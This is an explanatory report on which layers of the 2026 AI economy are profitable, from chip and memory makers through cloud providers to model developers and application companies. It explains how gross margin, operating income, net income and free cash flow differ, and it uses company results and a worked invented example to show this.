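# Which parts of the AI economy are profitable, and why the answer varies

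## The layers of the AI economy and the ways to measure profit

The AI economy is the chain of companies that make specialised computer chips, run those chips in data centres, use them to build artificial-intelligence models, and sell the results to businesses and the public. At the end of 2026, profits vary greatly along this chain. Makers of AI chips, and of the memory that works with them, earn large profits by every usual measure. The biggest data-centre owners earn healthy profits from renting out computers, while smaller ones that borrow to buy their chips often make little or lose money. Developers of the most capable models lose money or roughly break even. Companies that build products on other firms' models have fast-growing sales, but some have spent more on running the models than their users paid.

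Whether a part of the AI economy is profitable depends on the measure of profit and the period. A company can earn money on each sale, report a loss for the year and still take in more cash than it pays out.

### Four layers and the payments between them

NVIDIA, which designs the most widely used AI chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, nearly all of it from data centres. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), $60.1 billion of the data-centre sales came from hyperscalers, the very large technology companies that build and run data centres worldwide, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The other $47.5 billion came from industrial firms, other enterprises and AI clouds, which are specialised companies, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out AI chips. Memory makers such as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron belong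 to the same layer as NVIDIA. *一万亿美元砸向AI，真正赚到钱的只有这三类公司* (2026), an overview from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, puts their gross margins on AI memory at 75–85% in mid-2026 and attributes them to a shortage that new factories will end.

Hyperscalers and AI clouds make up the data-centre layer. They buy servers, supply the buildings, power and cooling, and rent out compute, meaning the capacity to train and run AI models. Their best-known customers are the frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable general models. Developers use compute for training, which they pay for before the model earns anything, and for inference, which means running the finished model to answer users. The cost of inference grows with use. Compute is a large expense. Close to half of OpenAI's total costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic,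 Adding It Up*.

Application companies make the products that the public uses most directly. Cursor sells a tool for programmers, and Perplexity sells a search service. Both have relied on models that other companies built, and such firms typically pay for each token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. Companies at this layer can grow fast while spending heavily. The Information's *Inside Cognition’s Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* reports surging revenue and a high rate of cash burn at Cognition, which makes the coding assistant Devin.

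Barclays estimates that for each $100 of revenue, a developer pays clouds $35–40 for inference, and the clouds keep $10–20 of that payment as operating profit. These figures come from 金融界's *AI模型赚100、云厂分40* (2026), a Chinese summary of the bank's report, and exclude what the developer pays for training.

The layers overlap. Google designs AI chips, owns data centres and trains its Gemini models, so much of its AI business involves no sale between layers and no price that outsiders can look up. Model developers also sell directly to the public, competing with the application companies that buy from them.

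### From gross margin to free cash flow

The *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market, compares an income statement to a set of stairs. Revenue is at the top, and another class of cost is subtracted at each step down. Each measure of profit is the amount left at a different step.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what a company sold. For developers and application companies, inference makes up much of that cost, but companies have some choice in what they count as direct. Perplexity reported a 2024 gross margin of about 60%. It had booked some $33 million of computing and network costs, mostly for free and trial users, as research and development. *有用户，有收入，AI 应用却不是好生意* (祝, 2026) reports that the margin turns negative when those costs are counted as costs of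 sale. Cursor's internal accounts for the quarter to January 2026 showed a gross margin of −23%, or about −31% with inference for free users included.

Developers can also record revenue in different ways. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a developer's product through a cloud company's marketplace, and the cloud company keeps $20. The developer may record $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, or just $80 of revenue. If its other direct costs are $40, its gross profit is $40 either way, but its gross margin is 40% by the first method and 50% by the second. According to 金融界's summary, the Barclays report warns that this choice alone can make two similar developers look very different.

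Operating income is revenue minus all running costs, including research, salaries and depreciation, before interest and tax. Many companies also publish an adjusted operating income, which leaves out items they choose, most often employee pay in shares. The adjustments barely matter for NVIDIA, which reported a gross margin of 74.8% under standard accounting rules and 74.9% under its own. For Anthropic, they can turn a loss into a profit. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the same quarter. On revenue of about $17 billion, the two results differ by more than $2 billion.

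Net income is what remains after interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. Those changes can outweigh everything else. Anthropic had a net loss of $42 billion in 2025, and Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, attributes $34 billion of it to an accounting charge. A further $80 billion loss arose, according to Mowshowitz, because the company's shares rose in value and it had to revalue notes it had issued to investors. That loss took no cash out of the company, whose cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion. Net income is therefore a poor guide to whether selling AI is profitable, though it does include the interest a cloud company owes on money it borrowed for chips, which operating income leaves out.

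Free cash flow avoids most of these bookkeeping questions. It is the cash a company's operations bring in minus capital expenditure, which is the cash it spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. But a year of heavy building looks bad by this measure, even if the buildings later earn back many times their cost.

### Why training counts at once and servers over years

When a cloud provider buys a server, it pays the full price upfront but spreads the expense over the years it expects the server to be useful. The part of the price it deducts from each year's revenue is called depreciation.

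American accounting rules mostly require developers to count the cost of training a model in the year they incur it, even though a trained model is also something that a company pays for now and earns from later. The rules contain no standard written for AI, as Crowe's *How to account for AI spend under US GAAP* points out, so companies have to apply older rules on software and research. EY's *A closer look at the FASB's amended guidance* (2025) explains that companies must expense research and development costs as they arise, including the cost of internal software built for a particular research project. They may record the cost of other internal software as an asset only once it is probable that the project will be completed and the software will do its job. Under rules that become compulsory for financial years beginning after 15 December 2027, software with novel or unproven functions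 fails this test until coding and testing have resolved the doubt.

A model that customers use over the internet normally falls under these internal-software rules, because the customer has no right to take a copy and run it elsewhere. Companies learn whether a frontier model works as hoped only late in training or afterwards, when they have already spent most of the money. They therefore usually expense development costs immediately, though EY says that a company has to examine each AI project on its facts. The standard-setter expects companies to record about the same amount of software as an asset under the new rules, or less.

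A growing developer's revenue this year comes from models it trained earlier, while its costs this year include training larger models that will go on sale later. Even if every model eventually earned back its costs, the developer could report a loss each year as long as its training budgets kept rising fast enough.

### One invented chain through one year

A made-up example shows how the measures of profit can differ. It follows one developer, one cloud provider and one chip maker for one year.

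The developer collects $100 from its customers. It pays the cloud provider $140 for compute ($50 for inference and $90 for training) and spends $40 on staff and other costs. Inference is the direct cost of what it sold, so its gross profit is $50 and its gross margin is 50%. Training, staff and other costs total $130, which leaves an operating loss of $80.

The cloud provider receives the $140. At the start of the year it bought $300 of servers that it expects to use for five years, so it records $60 of depreciation for the year. Power and upkeep cost $30. Its operating profit is $140 − $60 − $30 = $50, or 36% of revenue. But its cash falls by $190, because it received $140 and spent $330 on servers, power and upkeep.

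The chip maker sold those servers for $300. They cost $75 to make, which leaves $225, a gross margin of 75%. The company pays for research and staff out of that $225.

| | Developer | Cloud | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $140 | $300 |
| Costs charged to the year | $50 inference, $90 training, $40 staff and other | $30 power and upkeep, $60 depreciation | $75 production |
| Profit or loss | −$80 (operating) | +$50 (operating) | +$225 (gross) |
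| Cash in minus cash out | −$80 | −$190 | +$225 |

Every figure in the table is correct, even though the final customers paid only $100. Investors and lenders supplied another $270, of which $80 covered the developer's shortfall and $190 covered the cloud provider's. Of the $370 total, $40 went to the developer's staff and other costs, $30 to power and upkeep, and $75 to producing the servers. The chip maker kept the remaining $225.

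The three profit figures add up to a gain of $195, and the three cash figures to a loss of $45. The $240 difference is the part of the server price that the cloud has not yet deducted from its profits. The chip maker books its whole gain in the year of the sale, while the cloud spreads the server's cost over five years. During a building boom, the companies' combined profits can therefore exceed what their customers have paid.

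A single company that owned all three businesses would report a different operating profit, even though nothing physical would change. Sales between its divisions would cancel out, and it would record its servers at the $75 they cost to make and depreciate them by $15 a year. Its operating profit would be $100 − $40 − $30 − $15 = $15. Google does several of these jobs itself, so it falls partway between this case and that of three separate companies.

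Reported profit depends heavily on the period over which costs are spread. If the cloud's servers were assumed to last three years, its depreciation would be $100 and its operating profit would fall from $50 to $10. How long AI chips last is disputed. If accounting rules let the developer spread its training bill evenly over three years, its operating loss would shrink from $80 to $20. Neither change would affect cash flow, but borrowing would. If the cloud had borrowed the $300 at 10%, it would owe $30 in interest, which would reduce its $50 operating profit to $20 before tax.

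Whether the cloud company made a good investment depends on its future revenue. If the developer keeps paying $140 a year, the cloud company has $110 a year left after power and upkeep, or $550 over five years, against the $300 it spent. If the developer's investors stop funding it after the first year, the cloud company has servers still valued at $240 on its books and must find another customer for them.

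If the developer's $100 came from an application company whose own users paid it $80, that company would have a gross margin of −25%, not far from Cursor's. The public would have put only $80 into the chain.

### How far to trust each kind of evidence

Audited accounts are the most reliable evidence on real companies, because an outside accountant has checked them against a common set of rules. But they come out only once a year, and a large company's accounts can combine its AI results with those of a much wider business.

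Unaudited company figures come next, including most quarterly results, the interim quarters in a stock-market prospectus and the adjusted measures described above. A prospectus carries some weight because a company that sells shares to the public faces legal penalties for misstatements, but the regulator does not vouch for it. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. Figures that private companies announce outside any filing deserve less trust. These companies often quote run-rate revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. An investor whom 祝 interviewed had seen companies multiply revenue from their best single day of the year by 365.

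Leaks rank below both, though their reliability depends on what leaked. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through the writer Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. They show an operating loss of $20.92 billion and a loss of $60.4 billion after interest, tax and revaluations. Cape Fear Advisors treats them as "reported, not filed", which seems right because the numbers are probably sound but there is no official copy to check them against. Leaked forecasts are less reliable than leaked accounts. Before Anthropic published any accounts, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* repeated a press report that the company expected an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter of 2026. According to Rijo, the profit was $974 million, over $400 million more than the leaked forecast.

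In outside models, analysts estimate costs and margins that companies do not disclose. These estimates can contradict each other. In *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?*, Tunguz (2026) estimates that applications earn the largest share of gross profit, at 40%, followed by AI clouds at 28% and companies that sell inference at 24%. The investor Apoorv Agrawal nearly reverses this order. In a Stanford lecture reported by 赵 in *知名PE合伙人斯坦福授课*, he estimated that chip companies had received about 75% of some $300 billion in new AI revenue, and that their gross margins were about 75%, compared with 0–30% for applications.

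Much of the conflict comes from Tunguz's method and assumptions. He measures gross profit before chip depreciation, which leaves out the biggest cost of owning chips. Leaving it out would also raise the invented cloud company's margin from 36% to 79%. He assumes a 40% margin for applications, but 祝 cites a survey of 20 fast-growing AI companies by the investment firm Bessemer that found an average of about 25%. Agrawal's figures for chips are consistent with NVIDIA's published accounts, so his ordering has firmer support, at least for gross margin.

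Market prices are the weakest evidence of present profit. The price of a share or bond depends on what buyers expect the company to earn in future, as well as on interest rates and buyers' willingness to take risks, so a company's shares can rise for years while it loses money.

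## What the accounts of chip and memory makers show

### NVIDIA's quarter, line by line

NVIDIA's accounts are close to those of a pure AI chip business. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, data centre sales made up $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue, or 93%. Everything else it sells, including graphics cards for games, brought in about $8.2 billion.

The products it sold cost about $29 billion to make, which gives the gross margin of 74.8%. Research, sales and administration cost another $9.2 billion, leaving operating income of $77.5 billion, or $67 of every $100 of sales before interest and tax. Net income, after interest and tax, was $65.3 billion, or $56 of every $100.

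A year earlier, NVIDIA had revenue of $57.0 billion and operating income of $36.0 billion. Revenue has since doubled while operating expenses have grown by 57%, so operating income has grown by 115%. Net income rose only 9% from the previous quarter, although operating income rose 22%, because the previous quarter seems to have included unusual gains. At the 16–18% tax rate NVIDIA expects for the year, that quarter's operating income of $63.7 billion would have left about $53 billion, but the company reported net income of $59.7 billion. The other $7 billion or so probably came from outside the chip business, for example from interest or rises in the value of investments.

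NVIDIA now counts employee pay in shares as a cost in both its adjusted and standard figures (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*), which makes the two almost identical. Its adjusted profits in earlier periods left that cost out, so comparing them with current ones can mislead.

At its midpoint, the company's forecast for the next quarter implies that revenue per week will rise by about 4% and operating income per week will fall by about 2%. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* reprints the forecast, which is for revenue of about $130 billion, give or take 3%, a gross margin of 71–72% and operating expenses of about $11 billion. The midpoints give operating income of about $82 billion, but the quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13. The forecast assumes no sales of data-centre processors to China.

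### Four suppliers compared

NVIDIA designs its processors, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them. SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make memory chips, including high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacked chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data quickly.

All three companies reported record profits in their latest quarters. TSMC's operating margin was 58.7% (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). SK Hynix (2026) reported an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won, its first quarter with revenue above 100 trillion. Micron's operating income was twelve times that of a year earlier (박, 2026, *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*). The table converts SK Hynix's results to dollars at the exchange rate in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) and calculates TSMC's dollar profits from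 its margins. Percentages in brackets are shares of revenue.

| Company | Quarter to | Revenue | Revenue growth in a year | Operating income | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 103% | $77.5 billion (67%) | $65.3 billion (56%) |
| SK Hynix | 30 September 2026 | $78.8 billion | 328% | $62.8 billion (80%) | $30.0 billion (38%) |
| Micron | 3 September 2026 | $54.2 billion | 379% | $43.8 billion (81%) | $37.7 billion (70%) |
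| TSMC | 30 September 2026 | $46.7 billion | 41% | $27.4 billion (59%) | $23.9 billion (51%) |

The four operating incomes add up to about $211 billion for one quarter. Some of that has little to do with AI. TSMC also makes chips for Apple, and Micron's unit for phones and personal computers brought in about a quarter of its revenue.

The memory makers have only recently begun to keep more of each sale than NVIDIA does; Micron's operating margin was 32% a year earlier. TSMC has the lowest margin of the four and by far the slowest growth, even though NVIDIA depends on it. Its gross margin was 66.4%, down from the previous quarter, which *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) attributes to shipping more chips made with its newest process. TSMC's sales are still climbing, and it forecasts revenue of $52.3–54.3 billion for the last quarter of the year (Nordqvist,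 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*).

SK Hynix's operating profit is a better guide than its net profit to what its memory chips earn. Net profit fell 58% from the previous quarter, as Telecompaper's *SK Hynix posts record operating profit on AI demand* notes, while operating profit rose 38% to a record. Those growth rates imply a second-quarter net profit of about 95 trillion won on an operating profit of about 60 trillion, which is possible only with very large gains outside the company's normal business. SK Hynix is paying shareholders a special dividend from its gains on Kioxia, a Japanese memory maker in which it invested, so changes in the value of such holdings probably explain both the high second-quarter net profit and the fall that followed.

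### Why suppliers keep so much of the money

An AI server needs many specialised parts, and a shortage of any one can delay the whole machine. TSMC makes the processor. Other firms make the substrate, the small base board that connects a chip to the rest of the machine, and do the packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit. On 17 November, NVIDIA (2026) announced expanded agreements with substrate makers (Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics), packaging companies (Amkor and SPIL), TSMC and the manufacturer Foxconn. NVIDIA executive Debora Shoquist called the supply chain "a strategic advantage". A competitor that designed an equally good processor would still have to find factories to build it.

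Buyers have few suppliers to choose from. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung are the three major memory makers, and TSMC is the world's largest contract manufacturer of chips. NVIDIA also has software that many developers already use. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that NVIDIA's large orders keep its rivals from getting enough capacity at TSMC and other manufacturers. The orders do not prove that NVIDIA intends to shut rivals out, since they would also make sense for a company that expected to sell much more, but rivals face the same shortage either way.

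Suppliers also collect their money early, while the cloud companies that buy the chips take years to earn the money back in rent. NVIDIA spent $28.1 billion on dividends and share buybacks in one quarter. SK Hynix's cash grew by 26.5 trillion won, about $20 billion, in three months, according to *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (杨, 2026).

Some memory buyers now pay before delivery. Micron's long-term customer contract liabilities rose from $0.57 billion to $12.9 billion in one quarter, according to 财联社's *美光第四财季业绩、下季指引均超预期，盘后股价小幅震荡* (2026). A contract liability is mostly money that customers have paid for goods the company still owes them. Customers who pay years ahead help finance new factories and take on some of the risk that demand will fall.

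Once a chip is delivered, the buyer bears the risk that it will sit idle or become outdated. NVIDIA can even gain when its older products age. Vera Rubin, its newest generation of AI systems, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). If those systems make the previous generation less attractive to rent, the owners of the older machines, not NVIDIA, lose income.

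### How the memory shortage turned into profit

Micron's accounts allow a rough check on how much of its new profit came from higher prices. Its adjusted gross margin rose from 45.7% to 87.0% in a year. Given its revenue, this means the chips it sold cost about $6.1 billion to make in the 2025 quarter and about $7 billion in the 2026 quarter. That is a rise of roughly 15%, while revenue rose by 379%. Memory usually becomes cheaper to make over time, so Micron may have shipped over 15% more of it, but most of the extra $43 billion in revenue must have come from higher prices.

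A memory factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, so manufacturers can't add supply quickly. If customers want more chips than existing factories can produce, they bid up the price. Running a factory costs about the same whatever its chips sell for, so nearly all of the increase becomes profit.

The increases also reached memory for ordinary devices. In the quarter to 28 May 2026, Micron reported a gross margin of 87% for its phone and personal-computer unit, up from 24% a year earlier. In the quarter to September it was 90%, the same as in the company's core data-centre unit. Margins rose because AI orders took up factory capacity that could have served phone makers, who then had to pay more for what was left.

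HBM, the kind of memory most closely tied to AI, may have been less profitable than standard memory. Micron has signed contracts for most of its 2027 HBM supply at much higher prices, which it expects to narrow the gap in profitability. The high margins of 2026 therefore seem to come more from a general shortage of memory than from anything special about AI memory.

SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030, because advanced production is getting harder and new factories take a long time to build. It has an interest in that forecast, since customers who fear years of shortage are more willing to sign long contracts. Shortages can end, and SK Hynix and Micron both lost money in 2023, when the industry had more memory than it could sell at a good price.

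Long contracts could soften the next downturn for memory makers. SK Hynix has agreements with 14 large customers, including global cloud companies, that cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. The agreements usually run for five years, and the company is already discussing extensions with some customers. How well they protect its margin depends on the prices they set. If they guarantee volume but let prices follow the market, they would keep the factories busy in a downturn but would not preserve an operating margin of 80%.

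Micron's forecast is a small sign that margins may be near their peak. The company expects revenue to rise from $54.2 billion to about $61.5 billion in the quarter to November, but it expects its adjusted gross margin to fall slightly from the previous quarter, to 86.25%. One quarter's forecast is weak evidence of a turn, and 86% is still an extraordinarily high margin for a manufacturer.

### How long the margins could last

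The memory makers' high prices raise NVIDIA's costs. According to a summary reposted by Climateer Invest (2025), NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2025 that input costs were rising but the company was working to keep its gross margin in the mid-seventies. The forecast of 71–72% is below that. Blackwood points to memory costs and to the growing complexity of NVIDIA's products, which now combine processors, memory and networking in a complete rack. Shilov reports that rising costs have led NVIDIA to revise its pricing strategy for its 2028 financial year. If NVIDIA manages to charge more, it will pass the cost of the memory shortage on to the companies that buy its servers.

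NVIDIA's largest customers have a strong reason to design chips themselves. At a 75% gross margin, a product that sells for $100 costs NVIDIA $25 to make, so a company that buys enough of them could hire its own designers and still save money. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all have their own AI chips, and Google designed its chips with help from Broadcom, an American company that specialises in such work. A shift towards these chips would reduce NVIDIA's profit but leave much of TSMC's and the memory makers' business intact, because the chips still need advanced factories and fast memory.

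The accounts show no clear sign of such a shift, since NVIDIA's data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year. But this growth is weak evidence against a shift, because chips are scarce and buyers who cannot get enough of any chip have little reason to drop a supplier. NVIDIA is preparing for a mixed market by working with the chip designer MediaTek to connect customers' own processors to NVIDIA's racks.

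NVIDIA also depends on a small number of buyers. Hyperscalers accounted for 56% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter. The other buyers include AI clouds, which rent much of their capacity to hyperscalers and frontier developers, so some of this demand comes indirectly from the same few companies. If two or three of them cut spending, it would affect NVIDIA's sales to both groups.

NVIDIA's purchase commitments to its suppliers have grown faster than its sales. They rose 63% in the quarter to October 2025. By August 2026, commitments for memory alone had reached $160 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Shilov puts the total at $390 billion in November, or $540 billion including commitments to NVIDIA's customers. Shortly before the November results, the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $530 billion,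 including a rise of almost $250 billion in supply and capacity commitments in a single quarter, mainly for memory.

The $390 billion is about 13 times what NVIDIA spent to make everything it sold in the latest quarter, or more than three years of production at that rate. The commitments secure scarce parts while sales are growing, but if sales fell, NVIDIA could have to pay for memory and factory capacity it no longer needed. Losing one-tenth of the commitments would cost it $39 billion, about half of one quarter's operating income. NVIDIA could easily absorb that now, but such a loss would probably come when its income was falling too. Tom's Hardware reports that Jensen Huang, who stepped down as chief executive in 2026, had apparently begun to question whether the strategy was sustainable.

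With these commitments, NVIDIA has taken on part of the risk that chip makers usually pass to their customers. It still does not own most of the servers that run on its chips, but its future profit depends more than before on the servers' owners continuing to buy chips.

A reported SEC inquiry has raised a separate question about NVIDIA's figures. AFP's *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the SEC is in the early stages of investigating the company's accounting practices. Reuters could not establish which accounting issues the regulator was examining and noted that many investigations close without any action, according to the summary of its reporting in *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* (Ma, 2026). NVIDIA's shares fell 14% on 20 November, the day of the Reuters report.

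NVIDIA's quarterly results are unaudited and could be corrected, but only an enormous correction would turn its profit into a loss. If the company had to remove $10 billion of revenue from the quarter and none of the costs, it would still have operating income of about $67 billion. TSMC, SK Hynix and Micron keep separate accounts, and their results also suggest very heavy demand for AI hardware, though they don't show what NVIDIA earns on each sale.

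### Whether the buyers profit

Even perfect accounts from a supplier would not show whether its customers had made a good purchase. NVIDIA earns the same profit on a chip that serves paying users for five years as on one that sits idle for most of its life. The company does not report training and inference revenue separately, as Blackwood notes, so its accounts do not show how much of the hardware is used to serve paying users and how much to train models that have yet to earn anything.

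The suppliers' accounts also do not show where the buyers' money came from. A cloud company can pay for servers out of profits, with borrowed money or with rent from a developer that is spending its investors' cash, and NVIDIA would record the same sale each time. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $17 billion, was less than a tenth of the four suppliers' operating income. That comparison does not prove that buyers are losing money, because hyperscalers also use the chips for other purposes, including search and advertising. The suppliers' profits show only that customers were willing and able to pay for the hardware. Whether the hardware pays for itself depends on how much its owners can charge for its use, and for how many years.

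## What the accounts of cloud companies and data-centre owners show

Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, can pay for much of the cost of the chips in their AI data centres with cash from their large older businesses, while AI clouds such as CoreWeave depend heavily on borrowed money. Both groups rent out similar hardware and report very strong demand. But in the quarter to 30 September 2026, the cloud divisions of Amazon and Google kept more than $36 of every $100 of revenue as operating income, while CoreWeave lost $19 on every $100 of revenue after interest.

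### Three cloud businesses in one quarter

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had revenue of $45.98 billion and operating income of $17.77 billion, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). That is an operating margin of 39%. AWS brought in 23% of Amazon's sales and 63% of its operating income.

Google Cloud is smaller but growing faster. Its revenue doubled in a year to $30.71 billion. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts its operating income at $11.12 billion, up from $3.59 billion. Its operating margin rose from about 24% to 36%.

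Microsoft published the quarterly revenue of Azure, its main cloud service, for the first time, but gave no operating income for Azure alone (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). The closest figure is for a new division, Agents and Infra, which had operating income of $40.6 billion on revenue of $76.8 billion (杨, 2026, *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报*). Azure accounts for only 43% of that revenue. The rest comes from the Microsoft 365 office programs, software licences, support and other products, so the division's 53% margin is a poor guide to Azure's own margin.

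The table shows these results alongside each group's capital expenditure and free cash flow. Amazon's headline free cash flow figure covers twelve months, so it is not directly comparable with the other two.

| Company | Cloud revenue | Growth in a year | Cloud operating income | Group capital expenditure | Group free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $46.0 billion | 39% | $17.8 billion (39%) | $75.9 billion | −$42.4 billion (twelve months) |
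| Microsoft | $33.2 billion (Azure) | 48% | Not published for Azure | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Alphabet | $30.7 billion | 103% | $11.1 billion (36%) | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |

### How a profitable cloud division can coincide with negative cash flow

Depreciation explains most of the gap between the cloud margins and the cash figures. Alphabet's $51.4 billion of capital expenditure reduced the quarter's free cash flow by the full amount. If everything it bought lasts five years, the purchases will add only about $2.6 billion to costs in each later quarter. Some will add nothing at first, because a company starts depreciating a server or a building only when it is ready for use.

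The depreciation in Google Cloud's latest results therefore comes largely from equipment Alphabet bought when it was spending less. Its capital expenditure was $24 billion in the same quarter of 2025. If Alphabet kept spending $51.4 billion a quarter for long enough, its quarterly depreciation would climb towards that amount, which is more than the $40.6 billion of operating income the whole group now earns. Revenue would have to grow a great deal to keep margins where they are.

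Cloud companies' capital expenditure also pays for things outside their cloud businesses. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. The 2026 total includes robots and satellites, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Most of it is for Amazon's cloud business, AWS, according to 华尔街见闻 (2026), a Chinese financial news site that covered Amazon's call with investors. Alphabet's data centres also run Google's search engine, YouTube and the Gemini app.

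Amazon's free cash flow turned negative in 2026 as it spent more on AI. Amazon (2026) reported that its operations brought in $168.3 billion in the year to September 2026, $37.6 billion more than in the year before. But its net purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, mainly because of AI, so free cash flow went from an inflow of $14.8 billion to an outflow of $42.4 billion. It had still been positive, at $1.2 billion, in the twelve months to March 2026.

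Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects the company to spend significantly more in 2027 and AWS to grow by over 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Growth of 40% a year would take AWS's revenue from its present rate of $184 billion a year to about $360 billion. At today's margin, its operating income would roughly double, to about $140 billion a year. Whether the margin holds depends on how much depreciation the new equipment adds. Jassy also has an incentive to make optimistic forecasts, because he is asking shareholders to accept the spending.

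Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). At the third quarter's rate of outflow, that money would last more than two years. But Alphabet expects capital expenditure to rise from $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027. Its operations brought in $42.3 billion in the third quarter, according to *Alphabet（GOOGL）2026年Q3決算【3階建て米国株シリーズ第5回決算】* (Lounge Toritaro, 2026). At that rate, they would fall about $131 billion short of capital expenditure in 2027, a gap much larger than the amount raised in the share sale.

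Microsoft still takes in more than it spends. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the company's call with investors, puts cash from operations at $58 billion and cash paid for property and equipment at $39.4 billion, which leaves the $18.6 billion in the table. Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that the company expects free cash flow to remain positive in its financial year to June 2027.

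Microsoft's free cash flow leaves out some of its building costs. Its $45.2 billion of capital expenditure for the quarter includes $7.4 billion of finance leases, which are long rental agreements that accountants treat much like purchases. Microsoft pays for these leases over several years, and most of the payments do not count in free cash flow. If it had paid the $7.4 billion in cash during the quarter, its free cash flow would still have been positive, at about $11.2 billion.

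Microsoft's capital expenditure will reduce its profit sooner because more of it now goes on short-lived assets, mostly processors. Their share has risen from 50% to about 75% in a year, according to 财联社. Total capital expenditure rose by 30%, so spending on short-lived assets nearly doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion a quarter. Companies deduct a processor's cost from profit over a few years, but can spread a building's cost over decades. Microsoft's depreciation should therefore rise faster than its total spending suggests.

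### Why no filing isolates the profit on AI

American companies report results by the divisions their managers use to run the business, and none of these three runs AI as a separate division. AWS rents out AI chips, but it also sells ordinary storage, databases and processing. An AI product can use all of these, so even the company would have to decide how much of the cost of a shared building, network or engineering team to assign to AI. Outsiders could not check how it split those costs.

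Some AI costs and benefits also fall outside the cloud divisions. Alphabet's annual report for 2024 put the development of its general AI models among the costs of the group as a whole. If Alphabet still does so, Google Cloud can sell access to Gemini without bearing the full cost of training it. AI may also increase what Google earns from search advertising, but the cloud results would not include that increase. Google's cloud margin is also hard to compare with those of other clouds because the company designs many of its own chips, so the margin may include some of the profit that NVIDIA would earn on a sale to another cloud.

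The change in profit from one year to the next gives a partial answer. AWS added about $13.0 billion of quarterly revenue and $6.3 billion of operating income, so it kept about $49 of each additional $100 of revenue. Google Cloud kept about $48. AI accounts for much of the new demand, so heavy losses on AI would be surprising when the divisions' total profits grew this fast. These figures don't give a profit margin for AI, however, because cost cuts or higher prices in older services could have produced some of the gain.

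Microsoft's accounts allow a rough estimate of Azure's gross margin. AlphaSense gives a gross margin of 66% for all of Microsoft's cloud products on revenue of $63.9 billion, which is a gross profit of about $42 billion. If the products other than Azure have a gross margin of 80%, Azure's is about 53%, and if they have 75%, Azure's is about 58%. The 80% and 75% are assumptions, but Microsoft says the overall margin fell because Azure now makes up more of the total, which supports the idea that Azure's margin is lower than the rest. Microsoft also says that the margins on Azure's own products improved.

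Even the Azure estimate covers far more than AI, and it leaves out research, sales and administration costs. Usage figures do not show how profitable AI is either. Amazon reports that Bedrock, its service for running AI models, handled nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier. The profit on that usage could be large or small, depending on prices and on what Amazon pays the models' developers.

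Net income is even less useful, because it includes gains and losses on the cloud companies' shares in AI businesses. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon had operating income of $27.5 billion but net income of $62.6 billion. The difference came from $53.4 billion of other income, mostly from its investments in Anthropic. Alphabet's operating income rose by 30% in the third quarter, but its net income fell by 24% because its shareholdings lost $8.7 billion in value, after gaining $10.7 billion a year earlier.

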